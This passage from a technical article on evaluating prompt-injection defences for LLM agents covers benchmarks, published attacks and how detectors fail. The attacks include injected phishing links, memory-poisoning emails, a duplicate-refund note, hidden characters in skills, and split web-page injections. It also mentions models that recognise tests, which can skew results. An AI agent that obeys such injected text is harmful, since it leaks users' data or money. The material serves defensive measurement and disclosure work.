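|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 89% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 83% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 72% |
| PromptArmor | 60% | 89% |
| DataSentinel | 15% | 3% |
| PISanitizer | 1% | 3% |

PromptGuard and PIGuard stopped every attack on the short passages and very few on the long reports. The injected text is only a small part of a long report, which probably makes it harder to detect. Length may not be the only cause, since the user's task also differs between the short passages and the long reports.

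DataSentinel's apparent advantage on the long reports is misleading, because it flagged so many clean reports that the quality score for the summaries fell from 0.24 to 0.06 even without an attack. PISanitizer, which tries to remove injected text before the model reads it, did well on both sets, but it let through an average of 86% of attacks across the 13 sets when the attacker could adapt.

The injected tasks in *PIArena* are also more realistic than the common test of making a model print a fixed word. An LLM wrote each task to suit the document. The task was to add a phishing link, promote a product, falsely tell users that they had lost access, or fake a system failure. GPT-5 carried out 70% of these tasks on SQuAD v2, although the attack used no special wording around them. In earlier tests of agents, the ASR against GPT-5 was at most 0.2%. The results are not directly comparable, but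 one likely reason for the difference is that it is easier to get a model to add a sentence to an answer than to get an agent to make a harmful tool call.

### Nine ways in which injections differ

Adding scenarios does not help much if they all resemble each other. Chang and colleagues propose nine dimensions for describing an injection, each with two categories. They included a dimension only if it captured something the others did not and affected how a defence could work.

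| Dimension | The two categories | Why it matters to a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The system treats the source as untrusted or trusted | Restrictions on untrusted text do not cover trusted sources |
| Fragmentation | One text contains the whole attack, or several texts combine | A filter that reads each text separately may find nothing wrong |
| Visibility | The user can see the text or cannot | A person who checks the page may not see what the agent reads |
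| Interpretability | A person can read it directly or has to decode or translate it | The agent may understand text that a detector does not |
| Conditionality | The instruction always applies or depends on a condition | A trial run may not meet the condition |
| Agent state | The attack leaves no lasting change or alters something such as memory | Deleting the original text does not undo the change |
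| Topic | The attack is unrelated or related to the user's task | A related instruction is hard to tell from legitimate content |
| Intended effect | The attack changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content | A check on the names of tools misses a changed amount or recipient |
| User's task | The attacker wants to disrupt the task or let the agent finish it | A completed task can hide the attack |

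The categories describe what the attacker intends. If an attacker wants the agent to finish the user's task but the agent fails, the attack still counts as one that preserves the task. Otherwise, the same attack would fall into different categories on different models.

Chang and colleagues applied the nine dimensions to six published attacks on real systems. In one, the attacker posted an issue in a public GitHub repository. When a user asked an agent to resolve it, the agent copied information from private repositories into a public pull request. In another, the attacker put an instruction in a spreadsheet cell. The agent's reply contained a control sequence that caused the macOS Terminal to send customer data over the internet, although the agent made no unusual tool call. In a third, the attacker embedded an instruction in an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Microsoft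 365 Copilot summarised the document correctly and asked whether the summary was helpful. The user's answer then caused Copilot to store a malicious instruction in its memory.

The other three cases involved invisible characters in a skill (a reusable set of instructions) the user had installed, an encoded command in a PDF Claude was asked to follow, and an attack on the coding agent Devin that was split between two web pages.

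The researchers also coded nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo, LLMail-Inject, WASP and the published Gray Swan attacks. Most of the tests use an injection that is a single text, is visible, is in a form a person can read directly, applies without conditions, and leaves no lasting change in the agent. Of the six real attacks, only the GitHub case has all five features. The researchers chose the six for their variety, so the sample can't show how often real attacks differ from the benchmarks. It does show that working attacks on real products can have features that most tests leave out.

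A large benchmark can also cover few scenarios, as LLMail-Inject does with 208,095 attack texts across just four. Chang and colleagues measured coverage by looking at combinations of two categories from different dimensions, such as a hidden injection that also alters memory. Nine dimensions give 144 combinations (36 pairs of dimensions with four combinations each), and the nine benchmarks together missed 19 of them, or 13%.

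Most of the untested combinations involve unusual features. Of the 36 combinations that pair two less common categories, 15 (42%) had no test. The 13% figure understates the gap, because one test in any of the nine benchmarks was enough to count a combination as covered. A company that used only one benchmark would usually miss many more combinations.

### Forty rewritten AgentDojo cases

Chang and colleagues then checked whether missing combinations could hide real weaknesses. They paired each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace setting with a randomly chosen attacker goal. An LLM rewrote every case so that the injection depended on a condition, concerned the same topic as the user's task, and changed only the content of an action or reply. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna in every row of the table except the last.

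| Configuration | ASR, 40 original cases | ASR, 40 rewritten cases | Successes in rewritten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 17.5% | 7 |
| CaMeL | 0% | 2.5% | 1 |
| MELON | 0% | 20% | 8 |
| DeBERTa detector | 0% | 7.5% | 3 |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 7.5% | 3 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 0% | 17.5% | 7 |

On the original cases, GPT-5.6 Luna would have seemed to need no defence, and all the defences would have seemed equally good. The results on the rewritten cases contradict both conclusions, but the sample is small. Each case changes the attack success rate by 2.5 percentage points, so MELON's higher rate comes from one extra successful attack and isn't evidence that it made the agent less secure. The 95% interval for the undefended agent is about 9% to 32% if the cases are independent.

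MELON's failure makes sense because it checks only for tool calls that recur under its dummy task. An injection that only changes a figure in the agent's reply adds no tool call, and one that depends on the user's real request may not activate during the dummy task. CaMeL stopped every attack except one, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the user's tasks with CaMeL, compared with 90% with PromptArmor.

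The experiment does not show which change made the attacks work, because the researchers made all three at once and also let the LLM change the user's task. They chose GPT-5.6 Luna partly because it had resisted all the original attacks, so the starting rate of zero resulted from how they selected the model. The rewritten goals may also be less damaging. Reporting the wrong total on an invoice is usually less serious than leaking an inbox, although it could do as much harm if the user then paid the wrong amount.

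### Harmful or harmless goals

Researchers disagree about how harmful the attacker's goal should be in a test. Some use goals that break a model's usage policies, such as producing fraudulent content, while others use harmless goals, such as the unrelated tool calls in the agent-swarm study of Gemini models.

The argument for testing injections with harmful goals is that companies care about damage. An agent that can be made to print a meaningless word might still refuse to help with fraud, so a high attack success rate on harmless goals could exaggerate the danger.

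The case for harmless goals is that they measure resistance to injection separately from refusal to do harm. Suppose a model ignores the injected text in 60% of scenarios and, when it does not, refuses harmful requests 80% of the time. Its ASR is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, for harmful goals and 40% for harmless ones. The low rate for harmful goals mostly reflects the refusals. If the developer switches to a model that refuses less often, or the attacker makes the request look routine, that rate could rise towards 40% with no change in resistance to injection.

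Refusal also varies a lot between harmful goals. On Llama 3 8B, Cui and colleagues found that 32 of their 99 policy-breaking tasks never succeeded with any application or attack instruction, while 8 succeeded more than half the time. Requests for clickbait were among those that worked on all three models. Testers could therefore get a high or low average success rate by choosing different harmful goals. They need to say which goals they used and how many of each kind, as the framework in the measurement section implies.

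The choice between harmless and harmful goals may matter less when comparing defences. Across the six defences that Cui and colleagues tested with Llama 3 8B, the average ASR fell from 48.6% to 21.4% for permitted tasks (a relative reduction of 56%) and from 14.0% to 5.3% for policy-breaking ones (62%). Testing only harmless goals would have given a reasonable estimate of the average reduction, but not of the remaining ASR for harmful goals.

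Testers of agents can often choose an injected goal that both tests resistance to injection and represents a loss that a company would care about. Forwarding a contract to an attacker, for example, breaks no usage policy but can do serious damage.

### Goals close to the user's own task

Many benchmarks inject goals unrelated to the user's request. An agent might resist these because they are obviously out of place, yet still accept a small change to the work it is already doing. *On Task, Off Track* introduces NTBench, a benchmark of injections that attempt such small changes, called near-target injections.

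In one example, the user asks a banking agent to set up a recurring payment of 50. The fixed-target attack, taken from AgentDojo, is meant to make the agent change the user's password. One near-target attack, from the benchmark's "incorrect" track, would make the payment start a day late. Another, from the "harmful" track, would raise the amount to 51.

To build the benchmark, the researchers gave an LLM the user's request, the surrounding text and a correct answer. The LLM proposed wrong or harmful versions of that answer, along with instructions that might lead a model to produce them. LLM judges and people then checked the proposals, because a changed answer can still be correct. The researchers inserted each instruction as a plain sentence and gave every model the same three attempts per case.

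Near-target attacks succeeded more often overall than fixed-target attacks against all seven models, both in language tasks and for agents. In language tasks, the increase ranged from 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points for incorrect answers and from 1.7 to 17.3 points for harmful ones. Attacks on Meta SecAlign 70B succeeded 3.2% of the time for fixed targets, 36.7% for incorrect answers and 18.4% for harmful ones. The models also ranked differently on the two near-target tracks.

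These attacks require a well-informed attacker. The LLM that wrote them knew the user's request and a correct answer, which a stranger would usually have to guess. Guessing may sometimes be easy, since someone who sends an invoice can expect the recipient to ask about the amount due. The attacks also vary widely in severity, but a payment that is a day late counts as much as any other incorrect result, so the rates measure how easily an attacker can alter the agent's work, not how much damage the changes would do.

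At the extreme, the attacker's text contains no instruction. *PIArena* tested this by planting false facts in documents that a model used to answer questions. With SecAlign++, a successor to SecAlign, the ASR was 5% for ordinary injected tasks and 58% for planted facts. With PIGuard, the rates were 21% and 81%. Attention Tracker was the only detector that stopped nearly all these attacks, but it also blocked every legitimate question.

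It is debatable whether planted facts should count as prompt injection. The model is doing what the user asked but relying on a dishonest source, so a defence that looks for injected instructions would find none. The user gets a wrong answer either way, so a company would still need some protection. But reporting planted facts in the same column as hidden commands would penalise a defence for missing something it was never meant to catch.

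### Injections that wait in memory

A test that ends when the agent answers cannot detect harm that comes later. In the *Trojan Hippo Bench* attack described earlier, the assistant stores the attacker's instruction but sends nothing in the same session, so a test that only checked for an unauthorised email would record a failed attack.

Das and colleagues therefore continued the test for up to 100 harmless sessions, then had the simulated user mention a sensitive topic. The attack succeeded if the assistant emailed all the personal details in that message to the attacker. The table shows the ASR on Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 sessions for four kinds of memory. Of the two defences, one limits each stored entry to 80 characters, and the other stops the assistant from storing anything in a session in which it has read outside text.

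| Kind of memory | No defence | 80-character limit | No storage after outside text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of facts that the assistant updates | 85% | 85% | 0% |
| Facts that a separate LLM extracts (Mem0) | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Searchable pieces of past conversations | 85% | 30% | 5% |
| The most recent conversation history | 100% | Not applicable | 0% |

The character limit did not change the attack success rate (ASR) against the list of facts but cut it by three quarters against Mem0, so a result for one kind of memory would be a poor guide to another. The undefended ASR also varied by kind of memory on a different model, GPT-5-mini, where the attack succeeded 15% of the time against the list of facts and 85% against Mem0.

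Memory can also undermine defences that work within a single session. A detector may screen every email, but an instruction saved in memory returns later as part of the system prompt, which models tend to give more weight. Das and colleagues point out that training a model to follow its system prompt over other text could help the attacker in this case.

The order of the harmless sessions also affected the ASR. When the researchers shuffled them in 20 runs with the conversation-history memory, the ASR was 100% in 14 runs and much lower in the other six. A realistic test of memory therefore needs several histories as well as several attacks.

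### Attacks that unfold over several steps

An attack can also develop within one long task. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles refunds for a shop. The user has authorised two refunds, and the agent's records show that a third customer has already been repaid. The attacker adds a note to the system's response to the first refund, claiming that the third customer's earlier payment bounced. The agent checks the order, amount and recipient in the note against the genuine records, and they match. It then pays the customer again, at a cost of $3,612.59, and lists the payment in an otherwise complete report.

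After reading the note, the agent checked the records, which is sensible. It also made two correct refunds and produced a report. A test that checked only the agent's next action, or only whether it finished the user's task, would therefore have missed the problem. To find it, testers have to follow the run to the end and look for payments that nobody authorised.

Liu and colleagues collected 479 attacks of this kind that worked on Claude Code or Codex running normally. The attacks cover eight kinds of work and reach the agent in six ways, including through tool descriptions, memory and files. Each needs at least two connected steps. The program that wrote them first studied a complete run of the same task without an attack, so it had much more information than most outside attackers would.

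The collection has no attack success rate because the researchers kept only successful attacks. They say it shows that such attacks are feasible, not how common they are. Its main use is to test auditors, which are LLM-based checks that can block an action just before it takes effect. The researchers' own auditor, using Claude Sonnet 5, caught 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of the others. An earlier auditor, ARGUS, caught 44% to 47% and wrongly blocked 16% to 33%. The researchers have not yet tested their auditor against an attacker who knows about it, since they fixed all the attacks before running any auditor.

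### Everything that a terminal agent reads

An email assistant mostly reads messages, but a coding agent in a terminal reads file names, configuration files, error messages, archives and the output of its own commands. An attacker may be able to write to any of these. *INFUSE* tests these channels with 40 realistic tasks, such as fixing a program or deploying a server, and 56 attacks, including stealing keys and creating administrator accounts. The agent works in an isolated computer, where it can run any command.

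The researchers tested 19 models in 26,220 attacked runs without a defence. The mean attack success rate was 19.6% according to an LLM judge and 15.4% according to automatic checks for evidence such as a stolen file. The judge tended to miss attacks that people had labelled successful, so the true rate may be higher.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, and the researchers warn against reading the figure as robustness. The automatic checks gave it a rate of 11.4%. GPT-5 had a rate of 26.3% and still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. It often treated injected instructions as necessary preparation for the task, and a user who saw only the finished work might not notice this.

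Success rates varied widely with the kind of task. With a subset of 20 attacks, they reached 51.6% on a technical writing task and 49.1% on a security task. The security subject did not protect the model, although it might be expected to make a model more resistant to attacks.

*INFUSE* does not show that task length itself increases the risk from injections, although longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to encounter one. Models that took more steps in runs without an attack tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.50, but within each model the correlation between run length and attack success was about zero.

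Defences built for chat did not transfer well to this setting. On a subset chosen because attacks often succeeded there, the attack success rate was 58.2% without a defence and about 44% with either Llama Guard or Qwen Guard, two classifiers that screen for unsafe text. The injected text in a configuration file may look nothing like the harmful conversations these classifiers normally screen. Explicit warnings in the agent's prompt lowered the rate to 14.3%.

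### How often these scenarios occur

A benchmark can contain realistic scenarios and still have an unrealistic mix of them. None of the test sets in this section has scenarios chosen by how often they occur in real use. Das and colleagues note that no public dataset records what people ask of email assistants with memory, and *PIArena* acknowledges that its tasks may not fully reflect real-world use.

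The mix of tasks can change the average ASR a great deal. In the smaller test on Llama 3 8B, Cui and colleagues reported an overall ASR of 29.87% without a defence, based on 30 GPT prompts and 7 laboratory tasks. If the test had used 7 GPT prompts and 30 laboratory tasks, with the same average ASR for each type, the overall ASR would have been 18.4%. The mix can also affect which defence is best. When Das and colleagues weighted their utility results for different kinds of user, the best defence for people who mostly rely on memory was to store nothing after reading outside text, while for people who mostly handle email it was to store only what the user had written.

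Evidence from real systems helps show which scenarios are possible. Besides the six cases above, Das and colleagues report that security researchers have demonstrated attacks on the memories of ChatGPT and Gemini. *PIArena* cites OpenAI's observation that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories. This supports testing injections that look like ordinary business messages.

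However, published demonstrations are not a representative sample of real attacks. Researchers tend to publish new, successful attacks, while a company may never hear about a crude attack that failed or a subtle one that nobody noticed. Estimating how often injections occur would require counting the attacks, including unsuccessful ones, in a defined set of messages or web pages.

Even a good count of attacks would describe only current attackers. A company can estimate from its own records how often users ask for summaries or payments, and those proportions may stay fairly stable, but attackers can change their goals as soon as one stops working. If the email assistant becomes good at refusing to forward contracts, attackers may start trying to make it alter invoice totals, and a test set weighted by last year's attacks would contain few such scenarios.

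## From a matrix to a claim about a deployed system

Before it releases the email assistant, the company has to turn its table of attack success rates into a statement that customers can rely on. A supportable statement has this form:

> For system version *V* in configuration *C*, attackers with access *A* and budget *K* succeed in at most *x*% of scenarios drawn from *D*, with a stated confidence.

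*V* is the exact release of the model and the software around it. *C* covers the prompts, filters, thresholds, permissions and confirmation steps in use. *A* is what the attacker knows, sees and can write, and *K* is the number of attempts at each scenario. *D* is the population of scenarios and must come with a definition of success.

The part of this form that says "attackers succeed in at most *x*%" is hard to support, because it covers every attacker with that access and budget, including those who search better than the testers' program did. A confidence interval does not account for these attackers, because it allows only for chance in which scenarios the testers picked. The company therefore has to name the attack method in its claim, or argue separately that no likely attacker would do better.

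### What each missing term hides

The table pairs published results that differ mainly in one term. The version comparison comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and the configuration comparison comes from an Anthropic page on defences for its browser agent. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from that model's February 2026 system card. The Gemini 4 Argon figures are from the agent-swarm study.

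| Missing term | Test | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Coding scenarios, 200 attempts each | Claude Sonnet 5: 17.5% of scenarios | Claude Opus 5: 67.5% of scenarios |
| Configuration | Claude Opus 4.5 using a browser | Model only: 8.0% of attempts | With improved safeguards: 1.4% of attempts |
| Access | Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Reasoning hidden: 0% of scenarios | Reasoning visible: 8% of scenarios |
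| Budget | Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen | 1 attempt: 17.8% | 200 attempts: 78.6% |
| Scenarios | Claude Opus 4.6, 200 attempts | Coding: 0% | Operating a computer: 78.6% |

A seller could truthfully say that Opus 4.6 resisted 82% of attacks while operating a computer. A buyer who did not know that this figure is for a single attempt would badly underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

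The browser figures also show why *x* must be stated with its denominator. Anthropic counted successful attempts, and its attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. If all environments were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, a rate of 1.4% per attempt would mean at least one success in about 76% of environments. If the successes were concentrated in a few environments, the share of environments with at least one success could be as low as 1.4%.

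Leaving out the confidence level matters most when the observed success rate is zero. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate would be 2.3%. The result also depends on the configuration. The September system card describes browser attacks that Anthropic first developed against Opus 4.7, and says that they still succeed against more recent models without additional safeguards.

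### The email assistant, completed

The company has decided to ship the detector and the fine-tuned model together. Its table has a column for each defence alone but none for the combination, so it doesn't show how well the product resists attack. Multiplying the two adaptive attack success rates gives 27%, but that assumes the defences fail independently. The testers therefore run the same search against the assembled product.

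| Attack | No defence | Detector | Fine-tuned model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, 150 queries | 90 | 60 | 45 | 30 |

With 30 successes in 100 scenarios, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 22% to 40%. The strongest claim this supports is:

> The attacker can send one email, sees how the assistant responds to each attempt, and makes up to 150 attempts with the testers' search program. Against version 1.0 of the assistant, with the fine-tuned model, the detector at its release threshold and no confirmation step, this attacker succeeds in at most about 40% of scenarios like the 100 tested (95% interval 22% to 40%).

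The company should also state which model wrote the attacks and when the test was run, because a newer attacker model may do better. Saying "scenarios like the 100 tested" also assumes that they represent some wider population. The interval is too narrow if the testers built all 100 from a handful of attacker goals. For the claim to cover customers' actual use, the testers have to draw the user tasks from records of that use.

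The company cannot use this result to claim, "The assistant stops at least 60% of prompt injections," because that leaves out which attacker was tested and with what budget. A stronger search could succeed in more than 40% of scenarios. Against Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, the agent swarm's success rate rose from 13% at 150 queries to 34% at 320. The claim may also understate how well the assistant works, since it probably stops far more than 60% of the crude injections that strangers copy from one another.

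The company also can't say that three in ten attacks on its customers will succeed. The 30 are scenarios that the search broke within 150 attempts, so the success rate of a single email could be much lower. The testers also gave their attacker feedback that a stranger would usually lack, so even the rate per scenario may be too high for strangers.

A customer might still ask whether 30% is good enough. It may be for an assistant that only drafts replies, but if the assistant can send a confidential contract without asking, the company would have good reason to add a confirmation step. That step would change *C* and require another column.

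### Why an attack success rate is not an incident rate

An incident is a successful attack on a real user, and an incident rate counts incidents over a period or per user. An attack success rate is a different measure, and it does not predict how many customers will suffer harm. *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, from Snyk, which sells security software, calls its attack success rates "our empirical stand-in for likelihood". That substitution works reasonably well for deciding which of two weaknesses to fix first, if the same attacker could exploit both.

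Suppose the email assistant's 10,000 customers each receive 1,000 emails a month, or 10 million a month in total, and 2% of injected emails succeed. If one email in a million contains an injection, customers receive 10 injected emails a month and about one succeeds every five months. If one email in 10,000 contains an injection, they receive 1,000 a month and about 20 succeed. The incident rate is a hundred times higher in the second case, although the assistant and its attack success rate are the same.

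Attackers also choose their targets. A benchmark might give a finance director's mailbox the same weight as a student's, but a thief would prefer the director's. Attackers who can tell which customers have given the assistant more permissions will concentrate on them, so an average over scenarios may underestimate how often incidents happen and how much harm they do.

Anthropic's September system card points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without targeting anyone in particular. Since customers run the same version of the assistant, a text that works against one customer may well work against many others. Incidents would then come in bursts. An average of 20 a month could mean 20 every month, or one campaign a year with 240 victims.

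How many incidents a campaign causes depends on whether anyone notices it and how quickly the company responds. If a working attack text reaches 100 new victims a day, a company that blocks it after one day has 100 incidents, and one that takes a month has about 3,000. Noticing an attack also limits the damage from some incidents more than others, because a bank may be able to reverse a payment but nobody can undo the leak of a contract.

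The attack success rate and the incident rate can move in opposite directions. A product with a high attack success rate may have few incidents while few criminals target it. If it becomes popular, incidents may rise even though each new version is harder to attack. An improved defence can also cut incidents by more than it cuts the success rate, if it makes attacks so unprofitable that attackers leave.

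To measure an incident rate, the company would need records from the product in use:

- how many messages the assistant read, and what share contained an injection, including failed ones
- which users attackers targeted, and what permissions those users had given the assistant
- how many attempts each attacker made, and which led to a harmful action
- how many successes the user, the detector or an investigator noticed, and how many a later audit found
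- how long each working attack circulated before the company blocked it, and which version was running at the time

As well as counting the detector's alarms, people would have to check a sample of the messages it passed, because the attacks that matter most are those it missed. But if one email in a million contains an injection, a random sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none. The company could instead check a larger share of suspicious messages and correct for this when it calculates the rate, or audit the assistant's riskier actions, such as sending an attachment to a new address. For either method, the company would need customers' permission to have someone read their correspondence.

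Security companies publish sightings of real attacks. For example, *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, documents web-based injections observed in use. Sightings show that attackers have begun to try injection, which laboratory tests cannot show. Calculating how often agents encounter injections would also require the number of pages they read that contain none.

### Current published figures, term by term

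US government guidance has covered parts of the claim form since January 2025. That month, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), advised testers of agent hijacking to adapt their attacks to new systems, repeat their attempts, and examine results for each attacker goal as well as the average. CAISI later worked on the Gray Swan competition. In a 2026 post about it, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, described such competitions as a unique way to assess security under adversarial pressure.

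In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the 15 attacks were all different.

The table sets these figures beside two tests of Claude Fable 5.1 from the September system card and one result from the agent-swarm study. One Fable test uses a Gray Swan benchmark built from competition attacks, and the other uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack program. Probes are Anthropic's detectors for injected instructions in tool results. For the tracker, "not given" means neither press report includes the information.

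| Result | Attacker | Budget | Configuration | Scenarios | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker: Argon 2.3%, Nemotron 94.3% | Not given | 15 different attacks | Not given | Not given | "Compromised", not defined |
| Gray Swan benchmark: Fable 5.1, 1.0% | Draws on 1,804 old attacks that transferred well between models | 15 attempts | Standard blocking classifiers, no probes | 37, in coding, tool use and computer use | A harmful action, such as data theft |
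| Shade: Fable 5.1, 77.5% without probes and 45% with them | Program trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models | 200 attempts per scenario | Standard blocking classifiers, with and without probes | 40, in coding | At least one attempt makes the model follow the injection |
| Agent swarm: Argon, 34% | Agents running on Argon that revise attacks against the target | 320 queries per scenario | Filters outside the model off | 100 synthetic scenarios | An unrelated tool call |

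Gemini 4 Argon's attack success rate is 2.3% in the tracker and 34% in the swarm, and both can be correct. The swarm's attacker had over 20 times the budget, revised its texts against Argon itself, and aimed for harmless tool calls, which a model has less reason to refuse. A company choosing a model for an email assistant would learn little from the tracker's rate about a persistent attacker, and little from the swarm's rate about someone who tries a few copied texts.

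The results of the two tests differ even more for Fable 5.1. Anthropic calls it its most robust model to date on the Gray Swan benchmark, where Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 4.8%. But Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 against Shade. With probes off, Shade broke 31 of 40 scenarios on Fable 5.1 and 27 on Opus 5, and with probes on it broke 18 and 11. The success rate per attempt without probes was 9.26% for Fable 5.1 and 2.68% for Opus 5. This may be partly because Shade learned its attacks on earlier Claude models, and those attacks may happen to work better on one newer model than another. Shade also did not adapt to either model, so an attacker who did might break more scenarios.

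The probes cut successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by 78% but broken scenarios by only 42%, because an attacker with 200 attempts needs just one success to break a scenario.

The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 is based on only five successes in 7,124 runs, according to the system card. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the success rate of a single attempt is about 0.02% to 0.16%, which corresponds to roughly 0.3% to 2.4% within 15 attempts. That range includes the tracker's 2.3% for Argon, so sampling error alone could account for the gap between the two models. The comparison is doubtful in any case, because the tracker may have used different attacks.

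A new edition of the same benchmark can change the rate by more than that. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5. By September, the figure for the model was 4.8%. Between the two, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and began including answers from an older model when a classifier blocked a request. A reader who doesn't know which edition each figure comes from could mistake the increase for a decline in the model.

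Those substitute answers also complicate the version term. When Fable 5.1's classifiers block a request for cybersecurity reasons, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happened in about half of the coding runs, so the 0.3% rate for coding is a combined result for two models. Anthropic found no loss of robustness from the switch, but the mixture changes with each release. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026), so Opus 4.8 would probably answer a smaller share of the same test.

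A long report can still leave the terms unclear. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, published in October 2026, has 217 pages, but the blogger thezvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that many of its scores came with no way to tell what they meant. He calls the model's resistance to prompt injection world class, but also found that Google compared Argon with different older models on different measures, so that Argon always came out ahead. OpenAI summarises GPT-6 Astra in its system card as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol". That sentence specifies two versions and the direction of the change, but it would be true whether the attack success rate had fallen from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%.

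Newer models may also make the scenario term harder to satisfy. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic finds their real-world behaviour harder to predict as a result. Argon also recognises tests more often than earlier Gemini models. A model that suspects a test might examine a planted email more carefully than a real one, which would make the measured attack success rate too low. According to thezvi, the evidence on how much this affects Argon's results is mixed.

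### Disclosing the conditions without the attacks

Developers have good reasons not to publish working attacks, since criminals could copy them and, as Dziemian notes, future tests would lose their validity. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in withholding them. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, it uses attacks from its competitions to train both Shade and a filter that it sells, and this data gives it an advantage over competitors.

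Configurations are a harder case, because an attacker who knows a detector's threshold can prepare texts that score just below it. A company might therefore reasonably keep the threshold private. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle as long as the defence would still work if the threshold leaked, which the company can check by giving the threshold to its testers.

With secrecy, readers have to rely on whoever ran the test. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, but Forbes reports that it also works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection even though Nvidia developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Gray Swan, so the published ranking does not suggest simple favouritism. The ranking could still be biased in a less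 obvious way, because developers that receive competition attacks can train on them and may then do better on similar ones. Outsiders could judge this if they knew which developers had received which attacks.

Most of the claim form can be public without revealing any attacks. Anthropic's account of Shade gives the number of scenarios and attempts, explains how Gray Swan trained the attacker, and reports results with and without probes. Testers could also publish the outcome of every attempt under an anonymous scenario number, which would let readers calculate intervals and how often at least one of several attacks succeeds. They could describe each attack by its technique or by the nine dimensions that Chang and colleagues proposed. A cryptographic fingerprint of the attack collection would show whether two editions of a benchmark used the same texts.

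This kind of disclosure cannot reveal that the testers recorded their settings wrongly. Gray Swan found such an error in its results for earlier system cards. Runs of Claude 5 models were labelled as having no reasoning but had used it, because a default setting had changed. Catching such errors requires access to the system or to complete records of the runs.

Developers can give that access to a few outside testers under a confidentiality agreement. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Testers with similar access could draw their own injection scenarios, run them on the release configuration, and publish the completed claim while keeping the attack texts private. They could also replay a sample of the developer's attacks to check the published rate.

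The terms of access affect what testers can find. Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on, and says it is tightening security as its models become more capable. This brings the test closer to the product most people use, but outside testers can no longer measure how much of the protection comes from the model alone. If the classifiers later change, nobody outside the company would know how much of the old result still applies.

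Companies can also pay outsiders for successful attacks on live products, and a system card from Anthropic includes a section on one such bug bounty. A bounty tests the real configuration, and participants can try attacks the company never thought of. But they choose what to attack and may not report their failures, so a bounty can prove that a weakness exists without supplying the *x* in the claim.
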